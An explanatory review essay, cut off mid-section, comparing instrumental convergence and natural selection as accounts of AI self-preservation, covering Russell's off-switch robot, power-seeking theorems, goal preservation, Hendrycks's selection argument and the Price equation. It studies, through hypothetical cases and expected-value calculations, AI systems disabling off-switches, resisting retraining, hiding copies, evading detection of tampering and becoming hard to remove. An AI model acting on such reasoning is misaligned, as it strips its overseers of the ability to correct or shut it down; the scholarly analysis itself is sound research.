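# Natural selection and instrumental convergence as explanations of AI self-preservation since 2023

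## What AI self-preservation means and how it was explained before 2023

AI self-preservation is behaviour that reduces the chance that people will switch off, replace or alter an AI system, whether or not the system intends that effect. Examples include a program that hides a copy of itself from its operators and a chatbot whose charm makes its owners reluctant to withdraw it.

Two explanations of AI self-preservation have dominated the discussion. One is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. The other is natural selection, in which a population changes because variants with some heritable trait leave more copies than others. From 2008, instrumental convergence was the usual explanation. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks revived the explanation based on natural selection in *Natural Selection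 Favors AIs over Humans*.

### Three meanings of the phrase

Suppose a hospital discovers that its AI scheduling program copied itself to a second server the night before an update. Perhaps the program valued its own continuation. Perhaps it cared only about the staff rota, and worked out that the update would stop it from finishing. Or perhaps it did no reasoning and had inherited a habit of copying itself to spare servers from an earlier version, one of many the vendor had sold, which hospitals had kept because it was hard to remove.

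The same behaviour needs a different remedy depending on its cause. If the program values its own survival, engineers have to change what it values. If survival is only a step in a plan, it may be enough to let the plan succeed without the program surviving. If selection produced the behaviour, it will keep coming back, whatever anyone does to this one program, as long as hospitals keep the versions that are hard to remove.

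Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguished between a goal held for its own sake and a step in a plan. He observed that agents built like humans often seem to place some final value on survival. Designers could build an artificial agent that places none on it, but under a fairly wide range of conditions that agent would still have a reason to survive. Hendrycks gives the lancet liver fluke as an example of a disposition that involves no plan. This parasite makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does not intend this, but flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants.

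A single system can fit more than one description, because goals and plans concern what happens inside it now, while selection concerns its history. Humans, for example, have a survival instinct because of selection, and they also plan to stay alive for the sake of other things.

### How a model is made, used and retired

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start random. In pretraining, a program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text, in almost any style.

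To turn this into an assistant, developers train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a separate network learns to predict their marks, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well with that network. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, which developers also apply to tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming problems with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring ones. Developers do not write any goal, such as "stay switched on", directly into the weights. They choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring, and must then test the model to find out what they have made.

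On release, the company loads identical copies of the weights onto many servers, and each conversation or task is a separate run of one of those copies. Some companies instead publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Months or years later, the company retires the model, meaning it stops offering it, moves customers to a successor, and stores or deletes the old weights. The successor's training may start from those weights or from random ones, but it usually reuses much of the data and many of the methods.

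The "self" in self-preservation could refer to a running copy of a model, its trained weights, its values, or the line of successive models it belongs to. A running copy ends whenever its task finishes, which changes little because other copies continue. The weights outlast every running copy as long as somebody keeps the file. The values can disappear through retraining while the model stays in service under the same name, and they can also reappear in a different model. The line of models may continue after each member is gone.

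Bostrom thought that for software that can change bodies or copy itself, keeping its goals was in a sense more fundamental than keeping any particular implementation. Such an agent would have little reason to resist deletion if a successor with the same goals replaced it. Hendrycks focuses on the lineage instead. He counts information as passing from one model to the next even when developers train each from scratch, because they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. A model whose design every competitor copies has succeeded by Darwinian standards even if nobody keeps its weights, though it may have failed completely at its own goals, if it has any.

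### Lewontin's conditions

Whether natural selection applies to AI depends on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out for any population in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ from one another, these differences must affect how well they survive and how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect, so that prolific individuals tend to have prolific descendants.

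When these conditions hold, the population evolves. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Writers on AI usually shorten it to variation, retention and differential fitness.

The conditions for natural selection do not mention genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would also satisfy them. He added that selection can occur without scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster. Similarly, one AI model can make up a growing share of all the models in use, and another a shrinking share, while both are still gaining customers.

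Because these conditions are so general, selection is easier to claim than to show. Lewontin complained in the same article that biologists had widely accepted selection on units other than the individual organism, with very little direct evidence. The conditions also don't determine which trait will spread. For example, a farmer who breeds only from docile cattle meets all of them, and the herd becomes more docile.

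### From evolved programs to goals

The Darwinian account of machine survival came out of artificial life, a field whose researchers tried to create lifelike systems in software and other media. In *Artificial Life*, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin (1990) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that would reproduce and evolve away from their original form. Their closest existing example was the computer virus. One had halted computing at many American universities in 1988, but they acknowledged that viruses had so far evolved mainly through the work of human programmers. They feared military use most, warning that once self-reproducing war machines were in place, people might be unable to dismantle them even if they agreed to do so. Such machines would be hard to remove because they multiply; Farmer and Belin did not attribute to them any wish to survive.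 They expected humans to shape the innate drives of artificial organisms, at least at first.

The biologist Thomas Ray's *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1993) described how to run evolution on a real computer. The experimenter places a small self-copying program in memory, allows random errors in the copies, and lets the descendants compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote that evolution "never escapes from its ultimate imperative: self-replication". His *Digital Husbandry* (1995) argued that freely evolving programs do no useful work for people because they adapt only to perpetuate their own genes, and that anyone who wants useful programs has to breed them, as farmers breed cattle and rice.

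Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in early 2008, explains self-protection without relying on a population of systems or an evolutionary history. It argues that any system with a goal will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Self-protection is one of these drives because a system that is turned off cannot achieve its goal. In a March 2008 talk, whose transcript Omohundro later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess but which will resist anyone who tries to unplug it. He said he did not care whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

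Evolution had a minor role in Omohundro's talk. He said that competition between species or between firms makes agents more rational, but removes only the weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would try to remove all of its weaknesses. On this view, natural selection makes agents rational more slowly and less thoroughly than a reasoning machine can make itself.

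Bostrom named instrumental convergence in 2012 and argued for it without relying on natural selection. An intelligent alien would be a product of evolution, so it could be expected to have motives concerning food, injury and offspring. An artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of these. Bostrom still saw reason to worry, because even an agent that cares only about counting grains of sand would need to survive to keep counting. The argument for worry was now based on the premise that AI does not evolve, as the best-known argument against worry soon would be.

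### The 2019 exchange

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two go together in our history because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank and reproduce. AI systems, however, "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich sum up the optimists' position as the view that evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy might threaten humans, but intelligence they created themselves would not.

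LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, shared the article there, and a reader preserved the argument that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that nobody has to build in a survival instinct, because a machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee already has reason to disable a person who might switch it off. LeCun did not really dispute this logic, but said it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He added that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. Engineers could also add terms to the objective when something went wrong, he said, and as a last resort build a specialised machine to defeat the rogue one. LeCun also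 held that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, arguing that otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Zador doubted that attacking people would be a good plan for a robot if they could hit back.

A task that ends does limit a machine's reason to survive, though a company that buys a capable machine will rarely want it for a single short task. The promise to add terms to the objective later is weaker, because it assumes the machine will let people edit its objective. An agent with an instrumental reason to protect itself has the same kind of reason to protect its goals. Russell responded by pointing to Facebook, which by LeCun's account had once maximised clicks and then stopped. Russell thought this showed that clever people had already put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the episode unremarkable,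 since the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine learning researcher, suggested that the disagreement was about whether people can make the objectives of machines match human interests, and perhaps about how much risk each side would tolerate. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because developers trained each system in advance and it then executed its task without regard to the objective. That description is now out of date, because companies sell models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. It is still unclear whether such a model pursues an objective of its own while it works.

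A forum reply from the following month, *Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), defended LeCun's position better than LeCun had. It argued that to act on a vague request, a general-purpose machine must work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that it shouldn't go by way of Timbuktu. The same understanding ought to tell it not to kill a bystander, so some safeguards may come with general intelligence. Commenters objected that a machine can understand a request and still optimise for something else. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides had missed the real issue, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy for a machine, or that a machine will learn to seek power, given what people believe about its objective.

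Russell's style of reply still has supporters. Asked in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) whether Claude has a survival instinct, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive, even if nobody gives it that goal.

Nobody in the 2019 thread questioned the premise about evolution. Russell didn't need to, because his coffee argument also applies to a machine that did not evolve. Richard Mallah came closest when he remarked in passing that strong "socioeconomic drives" push people to make money from AI before they have made it safe. Four years later, Hendrycks argued that this kind of pressure does subject AI to natural selection, because developers and users copy some systems and abandon others, which meets Lewontin's conditions. His argument revived the mechanism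 that Farmer, Belin and Ray had described. One large difference is that their organisms reproduced themselves, whereas people do most of the copying of today's models.

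## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to survive

According to the instrumental argument, an agent can resist shutdown without any wish to live. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning and explain it to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted at him. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) included the advice to leave out human goals such as self-preservation in a list of bad reasons for ignoring the risk. He answered that "Death isn't bad per se", but that it is hard to fetch the coffee after dying.

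The argument has three premises: the agent has a goal that requires something to happen after the moment of shutdown, it knows that shutdown would prevent this or make it less likely, and it can act on that knowledge. A program that ranks the legal moves in one chess position may play extremely well and still give no cause for worry, because nothing in its calculation represents being shut down.

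Bostrom included the first premise in his version of the argument and concluded only that such an agent would care about its survival "to some degree". He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive". Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an instrumental reason to survive lasts only as long as survival serves the goal, whereas a frightened animal struggles whether or not its survival serves any further goal.

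### The coffee calculation

In a later set of slides, Russell's coffee robot concludes that it must disable its off-switch. That conclusion depends on whether the benefits of disabling the switch outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and failing to deliver it is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, and the time and effort of disabling the switch would subtract 0.02. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Disabling the switch guarantees delivery and yields 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the robot disables it.

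More generally, let p be the chance of shutdown, V the value of finishing the task, S the value that the robot's goal gives to being off, and c the value lost by disabling the switch. The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever p × (V − S) is greater than c. This formula has no term for fear of death. Raising S far enough removes the incentive to disable the switch.

| Value of shutdown to the robot | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
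|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the robot gets as much reward for being shut down as for making the delivery, it has nothing to gain by interfering. This fix is delicate. If shutdown brings slightly more reward than delivery, the robot does best to switch itself off at once. If the rewards are exactly equal, the robot will not give up even 0.01 of reward to repair a switch that has broken by accident. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes an earlier attempt to design such rewards, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

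Russell prefers to make the robot unsure of its objective. In Russell's (2019) model, the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −2, perhaps because the coffee is for somebody with a heart condition. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70. Waiting has an expected value of 0.90, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The off-switch is therefore useful to the robot, since the person's decision whether to use it reflects what the person wants.

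This depends on the person knowing better than the robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a proof that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch. If the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough. The coffee robot in the first calculation is sure that coffee is what matters, so it can only treat shutdown as a mistake.

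### How many goals favour staying on

An example of one robot with one goal is weak evidence that almost any goal gives a reason to survive. Turner had complained that both sides in the 2019 exchange skipped the question of probability, and he was preparing a formal answer. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states with actions that move the agent between them and a reward attached to each state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. Shutdown is a state that no action leads out of.

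Rewards can be assigned to states in infinitely many ways, so the proof compares each assignment with the others made by shuffling the same rewards among the states. For example, suppose a robot can go left to shutdown or right to two rooms, either of which it can stay in forever. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown gets the top reward in two of them. In the other four, a robot maximizing long-run reward goes right. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be the best outcome in only one of every hundred assignments.

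Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. In their Pac-Man example, the maze and ghosts stay the same, but an arbitrary reward function replaces the score. For most such functions, the best policy avoids being eaten straight away, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

They also defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain from there across many possible goals. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a free choice between two resting places has a power of 2/3. This definition does not by itself imply that optimal agents tend to seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and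 another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of its world and behaves optimally, which no trained model does. The result about shutdown also requires an agent that looks very far ahead. In the paper's example, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to choose either option, so the result depends on Bostrom's first premise.

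The assumption that matters most for real systems is that every reshuffling of rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers instead try to specify good rewards, and add that it may be hard to specify ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems establish that rewards compatible with shutdown are in the minority in many environments, but they do not establish how hard it is to specify one, and a developer who aims for that minority might still succeed.

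### Useful to have and rational to pursue

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, challenges a different step. Bostrom infers that because certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow denies that this conclusion, which is the claim that matters for predicting behaviour, follows. He writes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

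He then tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, so that each possible world independently gets a number for how much she likes it. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. That includes a choice between living and dying, since she is just as likely to prefer the worlds in which she dies.

Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or several stages. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, choices that open up further choices, and keeping her present desires. None of these protects her life as such. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Far more of the possible plans include roulette, so if she picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it, she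 will probably play.

The best reply is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He describes a situation by the set of lotteries it offers, meaning all the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. A destroyed agent has one lottery left. If it had survived, it could have obtained roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have had others as well. Tarsney proves that when one set contains another, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will run some risk to get it.

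Gallow and Tarsney disagree because they make different assumptions about what an agent can desire. Gallow's Sia can care about how an outcome came about, and so can value being dead differently from being alive but idle. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so it has no reason to prefer death to idleness. Tarsney's assumption better fits a machine whose task is to produce a result, such as coffee on a desk. It fits less well if training has also given the machine attitudes to its own conduct, and Tarsney leaves the study of agents averse to seeking power for later work. Neither claims that developers will produce random goals.

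Tarsney's vindication is limited, because many real options can't be ranked by power. He proves this with two options in a case with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome to a 25% chance, with the remaining nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Any measure of power would have to rank the two options, but which one looks more powerful depends on the goal, which was supposed to be unknown. Gallow's roulette game has the same feature, because the safe option offers certain survival, the gun offers further choices, and neither set of lotteries contains the other.

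Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since this would serve almost any goal. It may predict little in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things the agent values. Avoiding shutdown falls between these cases. It usually keeps more options open, but a machine that defies its operators may lose their trust and any benefits it brought.

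David Thorstad's critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) centers on the penalty for disabling the switch. Money would serve many of his goals too, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, if the coffee robot gives a weight of 0.15 to not defying its owner, the penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.17, and obeying scores higher than disabling the switch, by 0.90 to 0.83.

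Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger thesis, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He makes a good case that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it. But a system can preserve itself without wanting power over anyone, for example by quietly delaying its own replacement by a week.

He is less convincing on why capable systems will have the right scruples. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that such a model does not read instructions as literally as the machines in older thought experiments, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do in the middle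 of a long task, with real tools and an operator about to shut it down.

### Protecting the goal

People can also stop a machine from pursuing its goal by changing the goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both concluded that an agent would resist this. Omohundro allowed a few odd exceptions. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might add a goal of taking revenge even when doing so would leave it worse off, and let others see that goal, to deter attackers.

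*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the conclusion itself. Suppose that on Monday a robot wants to fetch coffee, and by Tuesday it has dropped that goal. It did everything the goal required on Monday, and on Tuesday it can't be failing to take the means to a goal it no longer has, so at no point was it irrational about means. Objecting that the robot gave up a good goal requires a view about which goals to have, and the instrumental argument was supposed to work without one.

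This seems right about an agent that drifts from one goal to another, but it is less persuasive when somebody else plans the change and the agent sees it coming. Suppose the engineers announce on Monday that they will retrain the robot overnight. The robot still wants coffee delivered all week, and it can predict that there will be none after the retraining. If it cooperates, it gives up a means to a goal it still has when it decides.

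A defender of Omohundro could also say that some AI systems will judge the whole future by their present values, and so will guard those values. That is plausible, but the prediction would then depend on how a particular system works. It would no longer apply to minds we know nothing about, which Omohundro and Bostrom intended it to cover.

Gallow thinks desire preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he is sceptical about the rest. In his simplest case, an agent called Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that settles which prize she will pick. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds instead of a single fixed one. If the scores for all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. He adds that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change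 its desires.

The timing problem does not affect the coffee calculation, because a robot facing an off-switch still has its goal when it decides how to respond, and it need not expect that goal to change.

### Goals with conditions and time limits

Boudry thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In an essay for Human Progress, he writes that evolution gave animals goals that persist from one situation to the next, and that people project these onto machines. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense and only within one game. No chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate. He therefore recommends giving AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, to be pursued only while the system is running and always subject to further instructions. He suggests that designers might also add a clause under which any resistance to shutdown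 sets the reward to zero.

The chess engine is a weaker counterexample than it looks because, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it has no knowledge of its plug and no means of guarding it, so it doesn't meet the argument's premises. Boudry's proposal to limit goals is more serious, but it doesn't contradict Omohundro, who had allowed that designers could counteract the drives. They still disagree about whether this is as easy as Boudry suggests.

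LeCun pointed out in 2019 that a robot has no use for survival once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom's answer was that an agent may never be certain it has finished even a small goal. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep recounting them for as long as there was no penalty for doing so, since there would always be some tiny chance of a mistake. A small penalty for time or effort would stop this. But a time limit gives no protection before the deadline. If a company asks an agent to run a six-month project, shutdown would interfere with the agent's goal throughout those six months.

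Telling a machine to "do this only while you are running" can give it either of two goals, and the wording does not determine which one a designer will get. If being off does not count as failure, Boudry has described the case in the bottom row of the table, where the incentive to stay on disappears. If the machine earns reward for as long as it runs, it has a new reason to keep running.

In theory, the clause against resistance works, but only if somebody notices the resistance, and it is weakest when somebody has already decided to switch the machine off. Suppose the coffee robot knows that its overseers will catch it tampering with probability q, and that it then gets nothing. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.98 × (1 − q). With a 10% chance of shutdown, obeying is worth 0.90, so a detection rate of just over 8% is enough to make obeying the better choice. With a 90% chance of shutdown,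 obeying is worth only 0.10, and the overseers would have to catch almost nine attempts in ten.

Developers would have to train a neural network to follow the clause by penalising resistance, and the network might learn to accept shutdown in general or only to avoid resisting in situations like those in training. Boudry is right that an intelligent machine need not have open-ended goals. Whether a given model has them depends on its training and can't be inferred from the instrumental argument.

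Boudry expects a robust drive to survive mainly where AI systems escape human control and replicate in the wild. The instrumental argument applies even to a single capable planner with no ancestors or rivals, and Bostrom applied his reasoning to a superintelligence with no serious competitor. But the planner must foresee its shutdown, see a way to prevent it, and give more weight to the unfinished task than to anything it would sacrifice by resisting. The argument gives no reason to expect self-preservation from a system that merely repeats habits its makers copied from earlier versions.

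## The 2023 view that competition selects for self-preserving AI

Hendrycks's March 2023 paper gives a reason to expect self-preservation from a system that only repeats inherited habits. Customers may keep the versions that are hard to remove, as with the hospital's scheduling program, and developers then build on those versions.

Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, bases this view on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually produces selfish behaviour. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, with or without intent. If both claims are correct, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish. He expects self-preservation to be a common but not inevitable form of selfishness.

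He regards some selection as certain once Lewontin's conditions hold, but thinks the degree of danger depends on how many different systems exist, how quickly they change and how fiercely their makers compete.

### One laboratory or many developers

Natural selection needs a population, but much of the earlier worry about AI concerned a single system that becomes overwhelmingly capable inside one laboratory. Hendrycks opens with a benign version of that scenario, in which a fictional company, OpenMind, discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to build a rival. All advanced AI then reflects the intentions of OpenMind's researchers, who happen to be trustworthy.

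Hendrycks thinks this very unlikely. He expects many useful systems to keep spreading gradually and to become competent at one task after another. In his more pessimistic scenario, which involves no secret discovery, companies adopt agents because they are cheap, adapt them to their own needs, and copy the designs that work for competitors. They also hand over more decisions each year because their rivals do.

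By early 2023 the news resembled this second story much more closely. Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine that February, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today". Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a longer survey published that June, recounts this episode and restates the evolutionary argument for a wide audience. It also describes how OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of OpenAI's safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too.

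These examples are good evidence of competitive pressure on companies but weaker evidence of natural selection. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their own policies, whereas under natural selection cautious companies would have died out and reckless ones would have replaced them. The claim that selection also acts on the AI systems themselves needs a further argument.

The June survey presents the evolutionary argument in its chapter on the AI race and discusses AI systems that seek power as a means to their goals in a separate chapter on rogue AI. It uses social media as a more visible example of selection on software. Platforms keep the recommendation algorithms and content formats that hold people's attention and discontinue the others, so the surviving ones become more addictive, regardless of their designers' views on addiction. The survey also includes a story in which humans lose control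 of the economy. In its early stages, people make more copies of the AI systems they like, including charming ones that form relationships with their users, and no system rebels. People later find those systems hard to remove.

### How AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary for several reasons. An army and an advertising agency need different things from an agent, and each will adapt a general model to its own purposes. Several systems can work in parallel, and combining the predictions of several models is usually more accurate than relying on one. A population of identical systems also shares every weakness, like a field of a single wheat variety.

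These are mostly reasons why variety would be useful, and they don't show how much of it there will be. The copies of one model that a company runs are identical, so selection can act only on differences between models and between the instructions, tools and extra training that customers add to them.

The comparison with biology looks most strained on retention, since AI models do not have offspring. Hendrycks replies that inheritance does not require reproduction. Ideas have nothing like chromosomes, but chemistry still descends from alchemy because people taught each other ideas and dropped the ones that failed. In his more modern example, web browsers, Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product.

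AI systems can pass on traits by similar routes, for instance when a developer imitates a rival's model or trains a new model on an existing one's output. Models can change beyond recognition within a year and still undergo selection, as long as each version resembles the one just before it. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, which applies the standard equation for evolutionary change to languages, notes that the equation covers any mode of transmission.

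But retention has to hold for the particular trait. Two generations of a model may share an architecture and most of their training data without sharing whatever made the older one hard to remove. Suppose the hospital scheduling program is hard to remove because the staff have built their routines around it. Since that dependence lies partly in the hospital, a rival that copies only the program's design will not inherit it, but the vendor's next version will, by fitting into the same routines.

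In an appendix, Hendrycks uses a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith. It requires that a particular trait itself help individuals leave more information behind, and that the trait be passed on without a bias towards changing it in another direction. His main text mostly uses the looser version, under which any similarity between successive systems is sufficient. The looser version can show that AI systems evolve in some respect, but not that they evolve towards self-preservation.

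The remaining condition, differential fitness, is easy to satisfy. Suppliers keep improving products that sell, and competitors imitate them. Hendrycks lists four traits that might help an AI system spread: being useful, merely seeming useful, preserving itself and gaining power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) later drew the same parallel more carefully, likening the training of one model to the development of a single organism, and natural selection to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban.

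### Why competitors choose weaker constraints

Hendrycks argues that competition leaves people less freedom to choose obedient AI systems than they appear to have. For the same reason, he sees little use in separating natural from artificial selection.

Suppose two companies each tell an agent to raise profits. One adds the rule "never break the law" and the other adds "don't get caught breaking the law". The agents usually behave identically, but occasionally a profitable crime is unlikely to be detected, and only the second agent's rule allows it to commit that crime. Over a year, the second agent gets better results. A customer who sees only the results will prefer it, and a competitor looking for a design to imitate may too, although neither wanted an agent that breaks the law.

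Human supervision disappears in a similar way. At first, employees check everything the agent produces. After they go some months without correcting anything, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company drops them. Later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones to save time. It may give the agent a bank account and the power to hire people. A company that refuses to do any of this pays more for the same work.

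Hendrycks imagines military commanders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AI systems more autonomy, and certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. In the June survey, the chance of defeat is 99%. If autonomy removes the risk of defeat altogether, which is a generous assumption, a commander should accept it unless losing control would be more than about ten times as bad as losing the war (99 divided by 10). For humanity as a whole, losing control would be far worse than that, since the scenario includes extinction. But people fighting for their country's existence may see little difference between the two outcomes. If the enemy's commanders reason the same way, both sides run the risk and neither gains an advantage.

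An agent that might break the law exposes its owner to fines, lawsuits and embarrassment, and some customers will pay for an agent whose limits they can rely on. The legal example leaves out these drawbacks, except that Hendrycks's rule-bending agent breaks the law only when the expected fines are smaller than the profits. The advantage of weak constraints therefore depends on how well the authorities enforce the law.

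His historical evidence is about a slightly different issue, the loss of transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand. Developers clearly gave up transparency for performance, which makes it more believable that they would give up other safeguards, but they did not choose neural networks for being disobedient.

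### The agent that is hard to switch off

Hendrycks applies this reasoning to self-preservation by comparing two AI systems, one that is easy to deactivate and one so embedded in daily operations that deactivating it would be seriously inconvenient. When someone wants to cut costs or try a new product, they are much more likely to deactivate the first system, and the second stays in use.

A system could become hard to deactivate by persuading its operators that a convenient off-switch makes it less reliable, or because nobody could understand a company's accounts without it. Hendrycks mentions chatbots that plead "please don't turn me off!" and chatbots that imitate dead relatives, since people may protect these chatbots whether or not the chatbots have feelings.

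"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" concludes too quickly that, by definition, an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate. This is true only if it is otherwise as good as the AI that does. Internet Explorer, one of the paper's own examples, was protected because Microsoft prevented users from removing it and certain websites required it. People abandoned it anyway because it was slow, unstable and insecure. A system can also last without spreading. A payroll program that one firm can't get rid of may run for thirty years without anybody else wanting a copy.

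*Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness over one period as its births minus its deaths plus one, so staying alive adds as much to fitness as leaving one copy. Suppose that, over some period, each agent in use leads customers to set up 0.3 new agents of the same kind on average. Customers remove 30% of the agents that are easy to switch off and 20% of those that are hard to switch off. The easy kind then has a fitness of 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.0, and the hard kind has a fitness of 0.3 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.1. The hard kind is fitter only because customers put off removing it, not because they prefer it or recommend it more often.

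### The Price equation

The standard way to calculate what follows is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Hendrycks appeals to it several times without writing it down. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the amount of a trait an individual has, and z̄ is the population average, so Δz̄ on the left is how much that average changes in one generation. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's fitness divided by the population average.

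Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference or everybody has the same amount of it.

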